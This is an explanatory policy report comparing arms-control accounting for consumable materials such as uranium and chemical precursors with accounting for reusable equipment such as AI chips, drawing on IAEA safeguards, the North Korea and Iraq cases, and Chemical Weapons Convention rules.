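# Consumable Materials and Reusable Equipment in Arms-Control Accounting, from Uranium to AI Chips

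## What arms-control accounts count and how AI computation is measured

Arms-control agreements limit weapons, and each party needs some way to check that the others are keeping to the limit. Looking for the weapon itself often works poorly, because it may be small, hidden or not yet built. Inspectors therefore often track the uranium, chemicals or machines needed to make it. Input-based accounting means verifying a limit on a product by keeping checked records of the things needed to make it. In recent years researchers have proposed extending this method to artificial intelligence by keeping accounts of the specialised chips that companies use to build the largest AI systems. A central question for this proposal arose well before AI: what changes when a treaty limits a product by counting an input that survives its use?

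Some inputs can be used only once. Enriched uranium that goes into a warhead stays there, and a chemical that reacts to form a nerve agent no longer exists as that chemical. A given amount of such a consumable material therefore supports only a limited output. Reusable equipment can make one product after another. The best-known example is the centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that concentrates the fissile part of uranium. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposes a way to police AI training through its hardware, Shavit (2023) notes that the same types of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how long they run and in what configuration.

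AI chips are also reusable equipment, and the case for counting them rests largely on how hard it is to count anything else in AI. As Shavit points out, anyone who holds a trained model can copy it undetectably, and an observer outside a data centre cannot easily tell whether the model being trained there is useful or criminal. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about data and algorithms, which spread almost for free once published. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects that inspectors can count, and the computing power one user is using is unavailable to anyone else.

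Such an account can limit production only if the product cannot be made without the input, the parties know roughly how much input each unit of product takes, and the records cover nearly all of the input that exists. A party with a secret stockpile could make the product outside the account, however well the records are kept.

### Stocks, flows and capacities

A stock is an amount on hand at one moment, such as 100 kilograms in a vault or 10,000 chips in a building. A flow is an amount over a period, such as the kilograms that leave the vault in a year or the calculations that the chips perform in a month. A capacity is the largest flow that equipment can sustain. An inspector cannot work out the flow from a machine's capacity alone, because the machine may have stood idle. To calculate a total, the inspector also needs to know how long the machine ran.

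The word "compute" obscures these distinctions because it has several meanings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, uses it to mean computing resources in general, but notes in a footnote that it can also mean the number of calculations a processor performs per second, or just the hardware. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) observe that treaty negotiators could set a limit as either a total quantity of calculation or a processing speed.

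A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used measures of both flow and capacity. As Sastry and colleagues describe it, companies had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a flow added up over the whole of training, and computing clusters able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, a capacity. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at full speed, would perform 10²⁶ operations in less than twelve days.

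### Chips, training runs and FLOP

An AI chip is a high-end data-centre processor intended for AI work. The usual standard of comparison is Nvidia's H100, which was the most widely used model in 2023 and 2024 according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. In a training run, many chips work together on a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. The chips repeatedly process examples, measure the network's errors and adjust the numbers to reduce them. The first stage of training, which uses the most computation, takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The same chips can also run the finished model to answer requests, which is called inference.

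Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. The number of FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures its speed.

There are two ways to calculate the total computation used in a training run. The hardware method multiplies four numbers: how many chips the developer used, the peak speed of each, how long they ran, and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they achieved. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Union's research service, puts utilisation for language models at 20% to 60%. Chips fall short of peak speed mostly because they wait for data to move through memory or for an earlier step to finish.

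The other method estimates training computation from the model and the amount of text it was trained on. Each piece of text requires about two operations per active parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) on the way forward through the network and about four on the way back. The total is therefore roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of pieces of text. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, this shortcut gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a gap of about 6%. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods give comparable results where developers have disclosed enough to try both. An inspector could therefore check a claim about a model against a claim about the machines that trained it.

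The European Commission (2025) sets out the same two methods in its guidelines for companies under the EU's AI Act. One of its examples is an image generator whose documentation reports 200,000 chip-hours on an older Nvidia processor. With a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10²³ FLOP. The calculation does not require knowing the number of chips, because a thousand chips running for 200 hours and a hundred running for 2,000 hours give the same total. The chip-day, one chip running for one day, is therefore a convenient unit for what follows.

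The formula gives only a rough measure of computation. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. It also counts every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision, although chips typically perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could therefore reach a FLOP threshold in about half the chip-days.

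### A fixed ceiling and a rising one

Suppose that a state holds a stock M of weapon-usable material and that each weapon takes a quantity q. The first weapon leaves M − q, the second leaves M − 2q, and production stops when less than q remains. So:

weapons ≤ M / q

Time does not appear in the expression. The state can work quickly or slowly, and the ceiling is the same.

Now suppose that it holds N chips, each with a peak of a FLOP per day, and runs them at utilisation u. Together they perform N·a·u FLOP in a day and N·a·u·t in t days. If a training run takes H FLOP, then:

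training runs after t days ≤ N·a·u·t / H

M can grow only if somebody brings in more material, and a sound account records that delivery. Finishing a training run does not reduce N, and the ceiling on training runs rises every day the chips stay switched on, with no delivery to record. Some researchers propose chip registries, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens to nuclear material accountancy. As a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk explains, the keeper of such a registry would make an entry when a chip changes hands, breaks or is retired. These entries would not cover completed training runs.

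International inspectors use a unit of 25 kilograms for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If one weapon needs that much, a stock of 100 kilograms supports at most four weapons, however long the owner keeps it. AI chips can be used again after each run. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, close to that of an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day at 40% utilisation. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore needs about 2.9 million chip-days. An owner of 10,000 such chips can finish one run in about 289 days and complete six in five years.

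| Chips held | Days for one run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Complete runs in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,894 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 289 | 6 |
| 30,000 | 96 | 18 |
| 100,000 | 29 | 63 |

The threshold and the utilisation are both illustrative. The threshold comes from the revoked US order, and the utilisation is the middle of the range that Erben and colleagues give. The 10,000 chips complete three runs in five years at 20% utilisation and nine at 60%.

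The number of chips an owner has does limit what it can train. The thousand-chip owner in the table needs almost eight years for one run, longer than the three to six years that Epoch AI gives as the typical life of Nvidia's AI chips. Shavit rearranges the formula to find the smallest number of chips that can finish a run in a given time. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 7,900 chips to finish within a year and about 32,000 to finish within three months. Erben and colleagues report that leading runs usually last two to four months and think it unlikely that any will exceed a year. A cap of 7,000 chips might therefore hold in practice, but it would depend on developers being unwilling to wait, and a government willing to spend fourteen months on a run could get round it.

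Wear also sets a weak limit. Without replacements, 10,000 chips would complete between three and seven runs in a typical lifetime. A treaty that let owners replace broken chips one for one would remove even that limit, because N would stay constant and t could grow indefinitely.

The size of the prohibited training run matters just as much. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Shavit calculates that ten H100 chips could repeat that in a year, assuming perfect utilisation, and ten is too few for any count of chips to detect.

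Chip time does get used up, though, because a chip-day used for one job is not available for another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a method based on this, called compute accounting. The operator of a data centre adds up all the computation that inspectors have verified, compares the sum with the total the chips could have done, and shows that the remainder is too small for a forbidden run.

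How hard that is depends heavily on fleet size. In a year, 10,000 chips supply 3.65 million chip-days. At the same 40% utilisation, their owner can rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP by documenting a little over a fifth of those chip-days. The owner of 100,000 chips must document 92%, and the owner of 1.7 million must document more than 99.5%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Even an honest operator's records may not be that precise. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so an operator might declare a run of 10²⁵ FLOP for which the hardware performed 1.5 × 10²⁵.

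### Durable, general-purpose and mass-produced

AI chips are durable, have many uses, and are made in very large numbers. Discussions of AI chips tend to conflate these three properties, but each complicates arms-control accounting in a different way.

The ceiling rises with time because the machines are durable, regardless of how many kinds of job they can do. A centrifuge, for example, is durable but does only one kind of job.

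An inspector who finds a general-purpose item cannot infer from its presence alone how it is being used. Arms-control specialists usually call such items dual-use, meaning that they have both permitted and forbidden uses. Shavit mentions climate modelling as a common job for AI chips and knows of no straightforward way to tell whether a given chip is training a neural network or doing something else. Even an AI developer uses much of its computing power for things other than large training runs. Epoch AI estimates that inference took about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025, and that experiments, rather than final training runs, took most of its research computing in 2024. The expression N·a·u·t / H therefore gives the most that a stock of chips could do, but it is a poor forecast of what the owner will do with them.

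Mass production makes it hard to keep complete records of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the equivalent of about 20 million H100s had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of these were running. Ten thousand H100s, enough for the ten-month run in the example, are about 0.06% of the number running. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the H100 equivalents sold to an owning company, which leaves about 4.5 million spread among China, smaller firms and unidentified owners.

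An industrial chemical may have hundreds of lawful uses and be produced in thousands of tonnes, but each tonne reacts only once. Wide use, large scale and reusability are therefore separate properties, and a measure that addresses one may not address another. A complete and accurate list of chip serial numbers would solve the problem of scale, but the number of possible training runs would still rise every day because the chips can be reused.

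### Questions for each case

Governments have kept accounts of fissile material, chemicals, laboratory supplies, centrifuges and missiles, and these inputs combine the three properties in different ways. Four questions help compare them with AI chips.

Arms-control inspectors might count kilograms, machines, finished products or hours of operation, and the choice of unit determines much else about the account. Material may leave the account when a factory consumes it, while a machine may leave only when somebody destroys it in front of a witness. The count could limit everything the owner can ever make, or only how fast the owner can make it, or it could merely show where the items are. Inspectors also try to maintain continuity of knowledge, which is an unbroken record, kept by seals, cameras and visits, of where items are and what has happened to them. After a gap in that record, they may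 be able to measure everything again and carry on, or they may have lost information that no later inspection can recover.

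## Fissile material and the material balance

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) bars most of the world's states from having nuclear weapons but lets them run reactors and enrichment plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that none of the uranium and plutonium in these facilities goes into bombs. Its inspectors audit each state's records and take their own measurements, under a system called safeguards.

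The standard terms, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (IAEA, 1972), make material accountancy the fundamental method, supported by seals and cameras. The aim is to detect in good time when a significant quantity of material leaves peaceful use, whether for weapons or "for purposes unknown". Inspectors can therefore raise the alarm when material is unaccounted for, even if they have not found a bomb.

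### Closing the balance

The operator of a nuclear plant divides the site into material balance areas. Each is a zone where staff can measure everything that enters and leaves, and can take stock of what is inside. They measure the stock at the start of a period, log every change, and measure again at the end. In its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the IAEA writes the comparison as:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

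PB is the opening stock, X the additions, Y the removals and PE the closing stock that staff measure. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. MUF stands for material unaccounted for.

A hypothetical plant starts the year with 500 kg of fissile material, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg, so its books show 520 kg. At the end of the year the staff find 515 kg, which leaves 5 kg unaccounted for.

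Whether 5 kg is alarming depends on how accurately the plant can measure its material. Where the material stays in intact, countable items, as it does at most reactors, MUF should be zero, and any other figure indicates a problem. Plants that process powders, liquids and gases almost never reach zero, because every measurement carries some error. Some report a negative MUF, an apparent gain. For these plants the IAEA calculates the standard error of the whole balance and checks whether the gap exceeds two or three times that error. At a plant with no missing material, a limit of two standard errors produces a false alarm in about one balance in 20, and a limit of three in about one in 370.

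In the 1970s the agency used operating experience to set out, as percentages, how precisely each type of plant should be able to close its material balance. The table applies some of those percentages to the 700 kg that the hypothetical plant had to account for. This is a simplification, but it gives the right scale.

| Type of plant | Expected standard error | Error on 700 kg | Gap of 5 kg, in standard errors |
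|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 1.4 kg | 3.6 |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 2.1 kg | 2.4 |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 3.5 kg | 1.4 |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1.0% | 7.0 kg | 0.7 |

At the enrichment plant, the gap exceeds even the looser limit, so inspectors would want an explanation. At the uranium fuel plant, whether they would want one depends on which limit they chose. At a reprocessing plant, which chemically separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, an honest operator's material balance would be off by 5 kg or more, in either direction, nearly half the time.

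### Significant quantities and detection goals

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making one explosive device cannot be ruled out. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20% of the fissile isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. For uranium below that level, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, the amount in about 10 tonnes of natural uranium. These figures allow for losses in manufacture, so they are larger than the smallest amounts that could sustain an explosion.

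Over each accounting period, inspectors must be able to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more. They must also be able to detect a sudden diversion in time, which the agency judges by how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb components. The agency assumes seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three months for the same materials in used fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore need to check a store of plutonium metal far more often than a store of fresh reactor fuel.

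The significant quantity also determines how many containers inspectors have to measure. Suppose a store has N identical containers and a thief would have to empty D of them to collect one significant quantity. To keep the chance of missing the theft down to β, inspectors must measure about

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

containers, chosen at random. If 100 cans each hold 2 kg of plutonium, a thief needs four of them, and inspectors who want a 90% chance of finding an empty one must measure 44. If each can held 8 kg, the thief would need only one, and the inspectors would have to measure 90. A cleverer thief could take 80 grams from each of the 100 cans. Every can would then be short, but only by 4%, and a crude instrument might not notice.

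A thief can also take material without falsifying any records, if the loss is small enough to pass as measurement error. The agency calls this diversion into MUF. If someone removed 8 kg from the reprocessing plant in the table, where the standard error is 7 kg, an inspector who reacts only to gaps above 14 kg would catch the theft about one time in five. At the uranium fuel plant, a missing 25 kg would be about twelve times the standard error, which is too large to overlook.

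Error in the material balance is a bigger problem at larger plants, because it grows with the amount of material in process while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. At a standard error of 1%, a plant handling eight tonnes of plutonium a year would have an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Accounting alone cannot give much assurance at that scale. Operators can close the balance more often and over smaller areas, and inspectors can rely more on cameras and seals.

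Inspectors can also add up the gaps from several periods. If the uranium fuel plant lost 5 kg in each of four periods, no single gap would exceed three standard errors, but the total of 20 kg would be nearly five times the combined error. This calculation assumes that errors are independent from one period to the next. A scale that always reads slightly high repeats the same error, which does not average out over several periods.

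### Why "consumable" is a loose word

This report treats fissile material as a consumable when comparing it with machines, but much of its processing does not use it up. Enrichment, for example, only separates uranium into portions with more and less uranium-235. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, so 1,000 kg contains roughly 7.1 kg of it. A plant might split this into 111 kg of reactor-grade uranium at 4% and 889 kg of depleted uranium at 0.3%. These contain 4.4 kg and 2.7 kg of uranium-235, which add up to the original 7.1 kg. In the accounts, natural uranium goes down while enriched and depleted uranium go up. Operators report the total weight of enriched uranium and the weight of the fissile isotopes in it, and an inspector can check both.

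Reactors destroy some material by splitting uranium atoms into lighter elements, and the operator records this as a nuclear loss. Other uranium atoms absorb neutrons and become plutonium, which the operator records as nuclear production. Nobody can weigh the contents of a running reactor, so the operator calculates both entries from records of how much heat the reactor produced. The operator can account for the change from one element to another because the physics is well understood.

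Even the uranium in a warhead is recoverable. After the Cold War, Russia took highly enriched uranium out of dismantled warheads and diluted it into fuel for power reactors. The owner of a stock of weapon material can therefore recover it from old weapons and reuse it in new ones, and over many years might build more weapons in total than the stock could support at once.

The account works despite this because the material is conserved. If a state's M kilograms are split between S kilograms in storage and n weapons of q kilograms each, then:

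S + n·q = M

Building a weapon moves q kilograms of fissile material out of storage, and dismantling one moves them back. Neither changes the limit of M/q weapons that a state with M kilograms can have at any one time, because no kilogram can be in two weapons at once. A trained AI model contains none of the chips that produced it, so the number of chips sets no similar limit on the number of models.

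Conservation also helps inspectors catch cheating between sites. When one country ships uranium to another, the IAEA matches the shipment against the receipt. If a drum leaves with 100 kg and arrives with 95 kg, there is a 5 kg difference to explain. A state might also try to cover a shortage at one plant by borrowing material from another just before an inspection, so that inspectors count it twice. Because the same material cannot be at both plants at once, the IAEA inspects them at the same time or within a short interval.

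### How material leaves the account

Under paragraph 11 of the 1972 terms, safeguards on material end when the IAEA determines that it has been consumed, is too dilute for any relevant nuclear use, or has become practicably irrecoverable. A state cannot make this determination on its own.

Diluting weapon uranium into reactor fuel would not remove it from the account, because reactor fuel still has a nuclear use. Dilution does reduce how much the material counts. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium-235 make one significant quantity in highly enriched uranium but only a third of one after dilution below 20%, and a state would then need months rather than weeks to make a weapon from it. Uranium that goes into alloys or ceramics can leave the account if the state and the agency agree that nobody could practicably recover it. If a plant stores waste because it cannot currently recover the material,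 the waste comes off the inventory but remains under safeguards.

Whether material is "irrecoverable" depends on cost and technology, and both can change. Under the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives inspectors wider powers, states must keep the agency informed about certain wastes containing plutonium or highly enriched uranium even after safeguards on them have ended. Still, the rule lets material leave the account once it no longer matters, which keeps the account from growing indefinitely. Dishonest operators can also exploit it by overstating how much they have discarded or burned. The glossary calls such entries "MUF tuners" because an operator can use them to bring the balance to whatever figure looks right.

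### North Korea's mismatched samples

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. On 4 May it submitted its first declaration of nuclear material. According to Fischer (1997), *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, officials showed the IAEA less than 100 grams of plutonium. They said they had separated it from a small reactor's damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990, and had separated no other plutonium from that reactor's fuel.

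Inspectors had not been present in 1990, and no seals or cameras had recorded what happened, but the inspectors had samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more the mix of plutonium isotopes in it changes. Reprocessing separates the plutonium from the waste but leaves traces of it behind. If the plutonium and waste samples came from the same operation, their isotope mixes should match each other and be consistent with the reactor's declared history.

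According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium from North Korea was inconsistent with the declared history of the fuel, and the plutonium and the waste were inconsistent with each other. Hans Blix, the director general, told the UN Security Council in a briefing that the IAEA (1993) published that the waste pointed to plutonium North Korea had not declared, and the declared plutonium pointed to waste inspectors had not seen. He compared the two samples to gloves from different pairs. The analyses also suggested that North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times, though it had declared doing so only once.

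North Korea called the discrepancies a fabrication, but satellite images supported the agency. They showed that one building at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre, which inspectors had visited and thought was single-storey, had a hidden lower floor whose layout suggested waste storage. Workers had covered another apparent waste site with earth and planted trees on it. Blix pointed out that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, while reprocessing leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste for every kilogram. At that rate, the declared 100 grams would leave at most about 20 cubic metres of waste, while a single significant quantity would leave around 1,600.

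The samples could show that the declaration was wrong, but Blix told the Security Council that inspectors could not tell from the analysis whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. To find out, they needed samples from the two hidden sites, but North Korea refused, saying the sites were military. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the agency's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement.

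In 1994, when the reactor's used fuel was due to be unloaded, inspectors had a second chance to reconstruct the past. The agency proposed a way of unloading the fuel that would let them work out the core's history. North Korea rejected the proposal and unloaded it hastily and in no usable order, which, as Fischer notes, made that analysis virtually impossible. A determined government can therefore spoil physical evidence that might otherwise survive for years without a guard.

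The Agreed Framework that North Korea and the United States signed later that year froze the plants and postponed the question of past production. In Fischer's reading, Washington decided it could accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, but not further separation. In its *Report by the Director General* (2002), the IAEA reported that it still could not verify the 1992 declaration. Hiroshima for Peace quotes the agency's September 2022 statement that it had had no access to any location in the country since April 2009.

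### Iraq's undeclared uranium

A declared sample in North Korea had made inspectors suspicious, but Iraq's declared material gave them no such clue. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the agency visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year. In a written answer to Parliament after the war (Hansard, 1991), the British minister Douglas Hogg said that the agency's reports had shown no significant diversion of material under safeguards, but that Iraq had still evaded safeguards in trying to develop nuclear weapons.

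*IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) describes what inspectors found when they returned in May 1991 with much wider powers from the Security Council. The old accounts had been largely sound, and the inspectors soon located most of the declared material. Iraqi staff had moved some of the highly enriched fuel during the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland, and they readily showed the inspectors where.

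The inspections covered only a small part of Iraq's programme, however. The buildings inspectors had visited took up little more than a quarter of the Tuwaitha site. In April 1991, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Iraq listed only material it had already declared before the war. In July, after inspectors had photographed a convoy carrying away enrichment equipment, it admitted to nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium, almost 40 significant quantities by the IAEA's measure. Some of it came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and Iraq had extracted the rest from phosphate ore while making fertiliser. It had also secretly worked on several methods of enrichment, including one that used huge magnets and that the United States had abandoned decades earlier.

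Better weighing would not have revealed any of this. The balance equation compares what should be in an area with what is there, and material that never enters a declared area appears on neither side. The 1972 terms applied to all the nuclear material in a state, declared or not, but in practice they confined routine inspectors to agreed points in declared plants. The clues that exposed the programme came from outside the accounts. Thorne reports that inspectors at Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, noticed a huge electricity supply that made no sense for such a factory. Intelligence agencies provided many of the other clues.

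The agency responded by trying to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. The Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997, requires states to report on more of their nuclear activities and gives inspectors access to more places. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, which can identify the isotopes in particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. These particles can reveal work that a state has not declared, but the agency must first choose which buildings to sample.

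An article in the IAEA's bulletin argues that inspectors with the protocol's powers would have prevented most of the hidden work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, and that the agency would have known more about Iraq's intentions if it had had wider information. The first claim is plausible because inspectors already visited Tuwaitha twice a year. It is harder to extend to Tarmiya, which the pre-war inspections did not cover.

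Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the older safeguards system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, and that Iraq's near success in building a nuclear weapon drove governments to strengthen it. He counts no known major failures where the Additional Protocol applies. This is encouraging, but his count would not include a secret programme that inspectors have not found. Baker also notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still depends on voluntary tips from national intelligence services to identify suspect sites. Governments have their own reasons for sharing or withholding what they know.

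## Chemical precursors and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Uranium remains uranium through almost every step at a fuel plant, so inspectors can weigh it again. A chemical plant, by contrast, turns one substance into another, and precursors, the chemicals that react to form a weapon agent, often have lawful uses in the same plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the weapons but allows the chemical industry to keep operating. Its 193 member states send yearly declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites the Convention as one of its models for restricting AI training.

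Under the Convention's definitions, as the OPCW publishes them, any toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds types and quantities that fit that use. Inspectors cannot measure intent, so the Convention also lists particular chemicals in three schedules and sets accounting rules for them.

### The three schedules

Schedule 1 covers weapon agents and their closest precursors, which have few if any peaceful uses, according to the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*. The Convention limits a state's stock of these chemicals, the amount it acquires each year and the capacity of the equipment used to make them. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them at any time and may acquire no more than one tonne a year, for research, medicine or protection against chemical attack. With small exceptions, it must make them at a single site, where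 no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres and the combined volume of vessels larger than five litres may not exceed 500 litres.

Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with wider commercial uses, and states may make any amount of them for permitted purposes. Schedule 3 includes phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which armies used in the First World War and industry now uses in bulk. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* sets the yearly amounts above which a site must declare its activity and can be routinely inspected.

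| Chemical | Site declares above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals, site total | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| An unscheduled organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

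For Schedule 2, the amounts apply to making, processing or consuming the chemical. For the rows below it, they apply only to making it.

National declarations follow the same division. For each Schedule 2 chemical, a state reports how much it produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported. For Schedule 3 it reports only production, imports and exports, so nobody can work out from the declarations what became of the material. Sites also report their Schedule 3 output in broad bands, so a plant that makes 11,000 tonnes a year reports the same band as one that makes 99,000 tonnes.

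### From import to end product

The Convention defines production as the formation of a chemical through a reaction. It defines processing as a physical step, such as mixing or purifying, that does not convert the chemical into another, and consumption as the chemical's conversion into another through a reaction.

Thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 precursor of mustard gas, shows how the three work. Manufacturers use it as a solvent in some inks and textile dyes, and as a starting material for products such as plasticisers, which make plastics flexible. Suppose a company imports 40 tonnes in a year, mixes 12 tonnes into ink, reacts 20 tonnes to make a plasticiser and keeps 8 tonnes in a tank.

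The exporting and importing countries both declare the shipment. Because the company handles more than one tonne, its site must also declare that it imported 40 tonnes, processed 12 and consumed 20, and state the purpose and the types of product. Before the year began, it had to declare how much it expected to process and consume, so inspectors can compare the plan with the outcome.

The 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol in the ink are chemically unchanged, and a chemist could in principle recover them. But states generally need not declare mixtures containing 30% or less of a Schedule 2 precursor. If the ink is 20% thiodiglycol, it can leave the factory, and even the country, without another declaration.

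The company consumed the 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol by converting them into plasticiser. Unless the plasticiser is itself a scheduled chemical, the accounting for that material ends there. The IAEA decides when safeguards on uranium end, but here the company records the consumption itself, and an inspector may or may not check the entry later.

The 8 tonnes in the tank do not appear in the declaration, because the form for Schedule 2 sites has no line for stock. The form also has no line for purchases from domestic suppliers. A material balance needs both figures, so inspectors have to get them from the site's own records.

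This makes a false claim of consumption an attractive way to hide a diversion. Suppose the company secretly removes 5 of the 8 tonnes in the tank and reports 25 tonnes consumed instead of 20. The books now show 3 tonnes remaining, which is what an inspector who measures the tank will find. Even a careful measurement of what remains cannot expose the false figure, because it is in the removals.

An inspector might still notice that there is too little plasticiser. If each tonne of thiodiglycol should yield two tonnes of plasticiser, 25 tonnes should have made 50, but the company has only 40. Chemical reactions rarely convert all of the starting material, though, so the company could say that its yield was 80%. To challenge that, the inspector would need production records from earlier years, sales records or evidence from the waste. Outsiders cannot calculate a chemical yield the way they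 can calculate losses in a nuclear reactor, because the yield depends on how well the factory ran the process.

Another weakness of the legal category is that it covers turning thiodiglycol into mustard gas, since this is also a conversion into another chemical. An entry for consumption can therefore be accurate even when the activity it records is a crime. For this reason, inspectors at Schedule 2 sites look for any sign of Schedule 1 chemicals as well as checking quantities. They may examine records, feed pipes, the outside of reaction vessels and waste areas. They give at least 48 hours' notice and normally stay no longer than 96 hours.

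The thresholds leave a simpler gap, because 40 buyers who each used one tonne would not have to declare their sites. The national import figure would still include all 40 tonnes.

### When exporters and importers disagree

The OPCW can check international trade without relying on one company's honesty, because two governments report the same shipment. Their figures usually differ. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) reports the OPCW's results for 2019, when states declared 1,603 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. Of the 817 transfers above the declaration thresholds, 581, or 71%, did not match. The mismatches involved 92 countries, and the rate had been similar in earlier years.

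The OPCW counts a mismatch when one side declares a transfer above the threshold and the other declares nothing, or when their figures differ by more than the threshold. The threshold is one tonne for a Schedule 2 precursor and 30 tonnes for a Schedule 3 chemical, so the 71% leaves out smaller differences.

Most known causes of the mismatches are innocent. The OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017) attributes those for 2015 mainly to differences in how governments apply the rules and collect data. Some get their figures from customs officials and others from companies or export licences. OPCW guidance (2022) describes another common error, in which a country counts the whole weight of a mixture instead of the weight of the scheduled chemical in it. If a 100-tonne shipment is 40% thiodiglycol, one government may declare 40 tonnes and the other 100.

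A cargo that leaves port in December and arrives in January can also produce a mismatch in both years' declarations. Countries may also set different minimum amounts for declaration. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025) notes that Britain has no minimum for declaring Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. If four firms in another country each bought 600 kg from British suppliers, Britain would report 2.4 tonnes, but that country might report nothing if it collected data only from larger importers.

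More specific customs codes have not solved the problem. In January 2017 the 33 most traded scheduled chemicals received their own international codes. Thiodiglycol, for example, had previously shared a code with other sulphur compounds. Two years later the mismatch rate was about the same, though some countries may have been slow to adopt the new codes.

A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of diversion. Unlike at a uranium plant, inspectors have no expected error to compare it with, and a diverted shipment would be one unexplained difference among several hundred. Inspectors also cannot use trade data to detect a diversion that happens after both countries have correctly recorded the delivery, as in the thiodiglycol example.

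### Destroying and converting weapons plants

The Convention's negotiators included equipment as well as chemicals because a state could otherwise have destroyed its stock of nerve agent and made the same amount again the following year. A chemical weapons production facility is, broadly, any equipment that a state has designed, built or used since 1946 for the last stage of making an agent or for filling weapons, together with the building around it.

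The Convention divides the equipment in a chemical weapons production facility into two classes. Specialised equipment includes the main production line, filling machines, anything that has touched an agent, and equipment with features an ordinary factory would not have, such as unusual corrosion-resistant alloys. Standard equipment is what the chemical industry generally uses.

A state first had to shut each plant down by disconnecting the machinery, blocking pipes and cutting off road and rail access for heavy transport. Inspectors checked the inventory and fitted seals and other devices to show whether anyone restarted production or removed equipment. They could return up to four times a year. The state then had to destroy the buildings and both classes of equipment, with inspectors present. For plants that made Schedule 1 chemicals, the treaty measured progress by how many tonnes of agent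 a plant could make in a year, and gave states ten years to reduce that capacity to zero.

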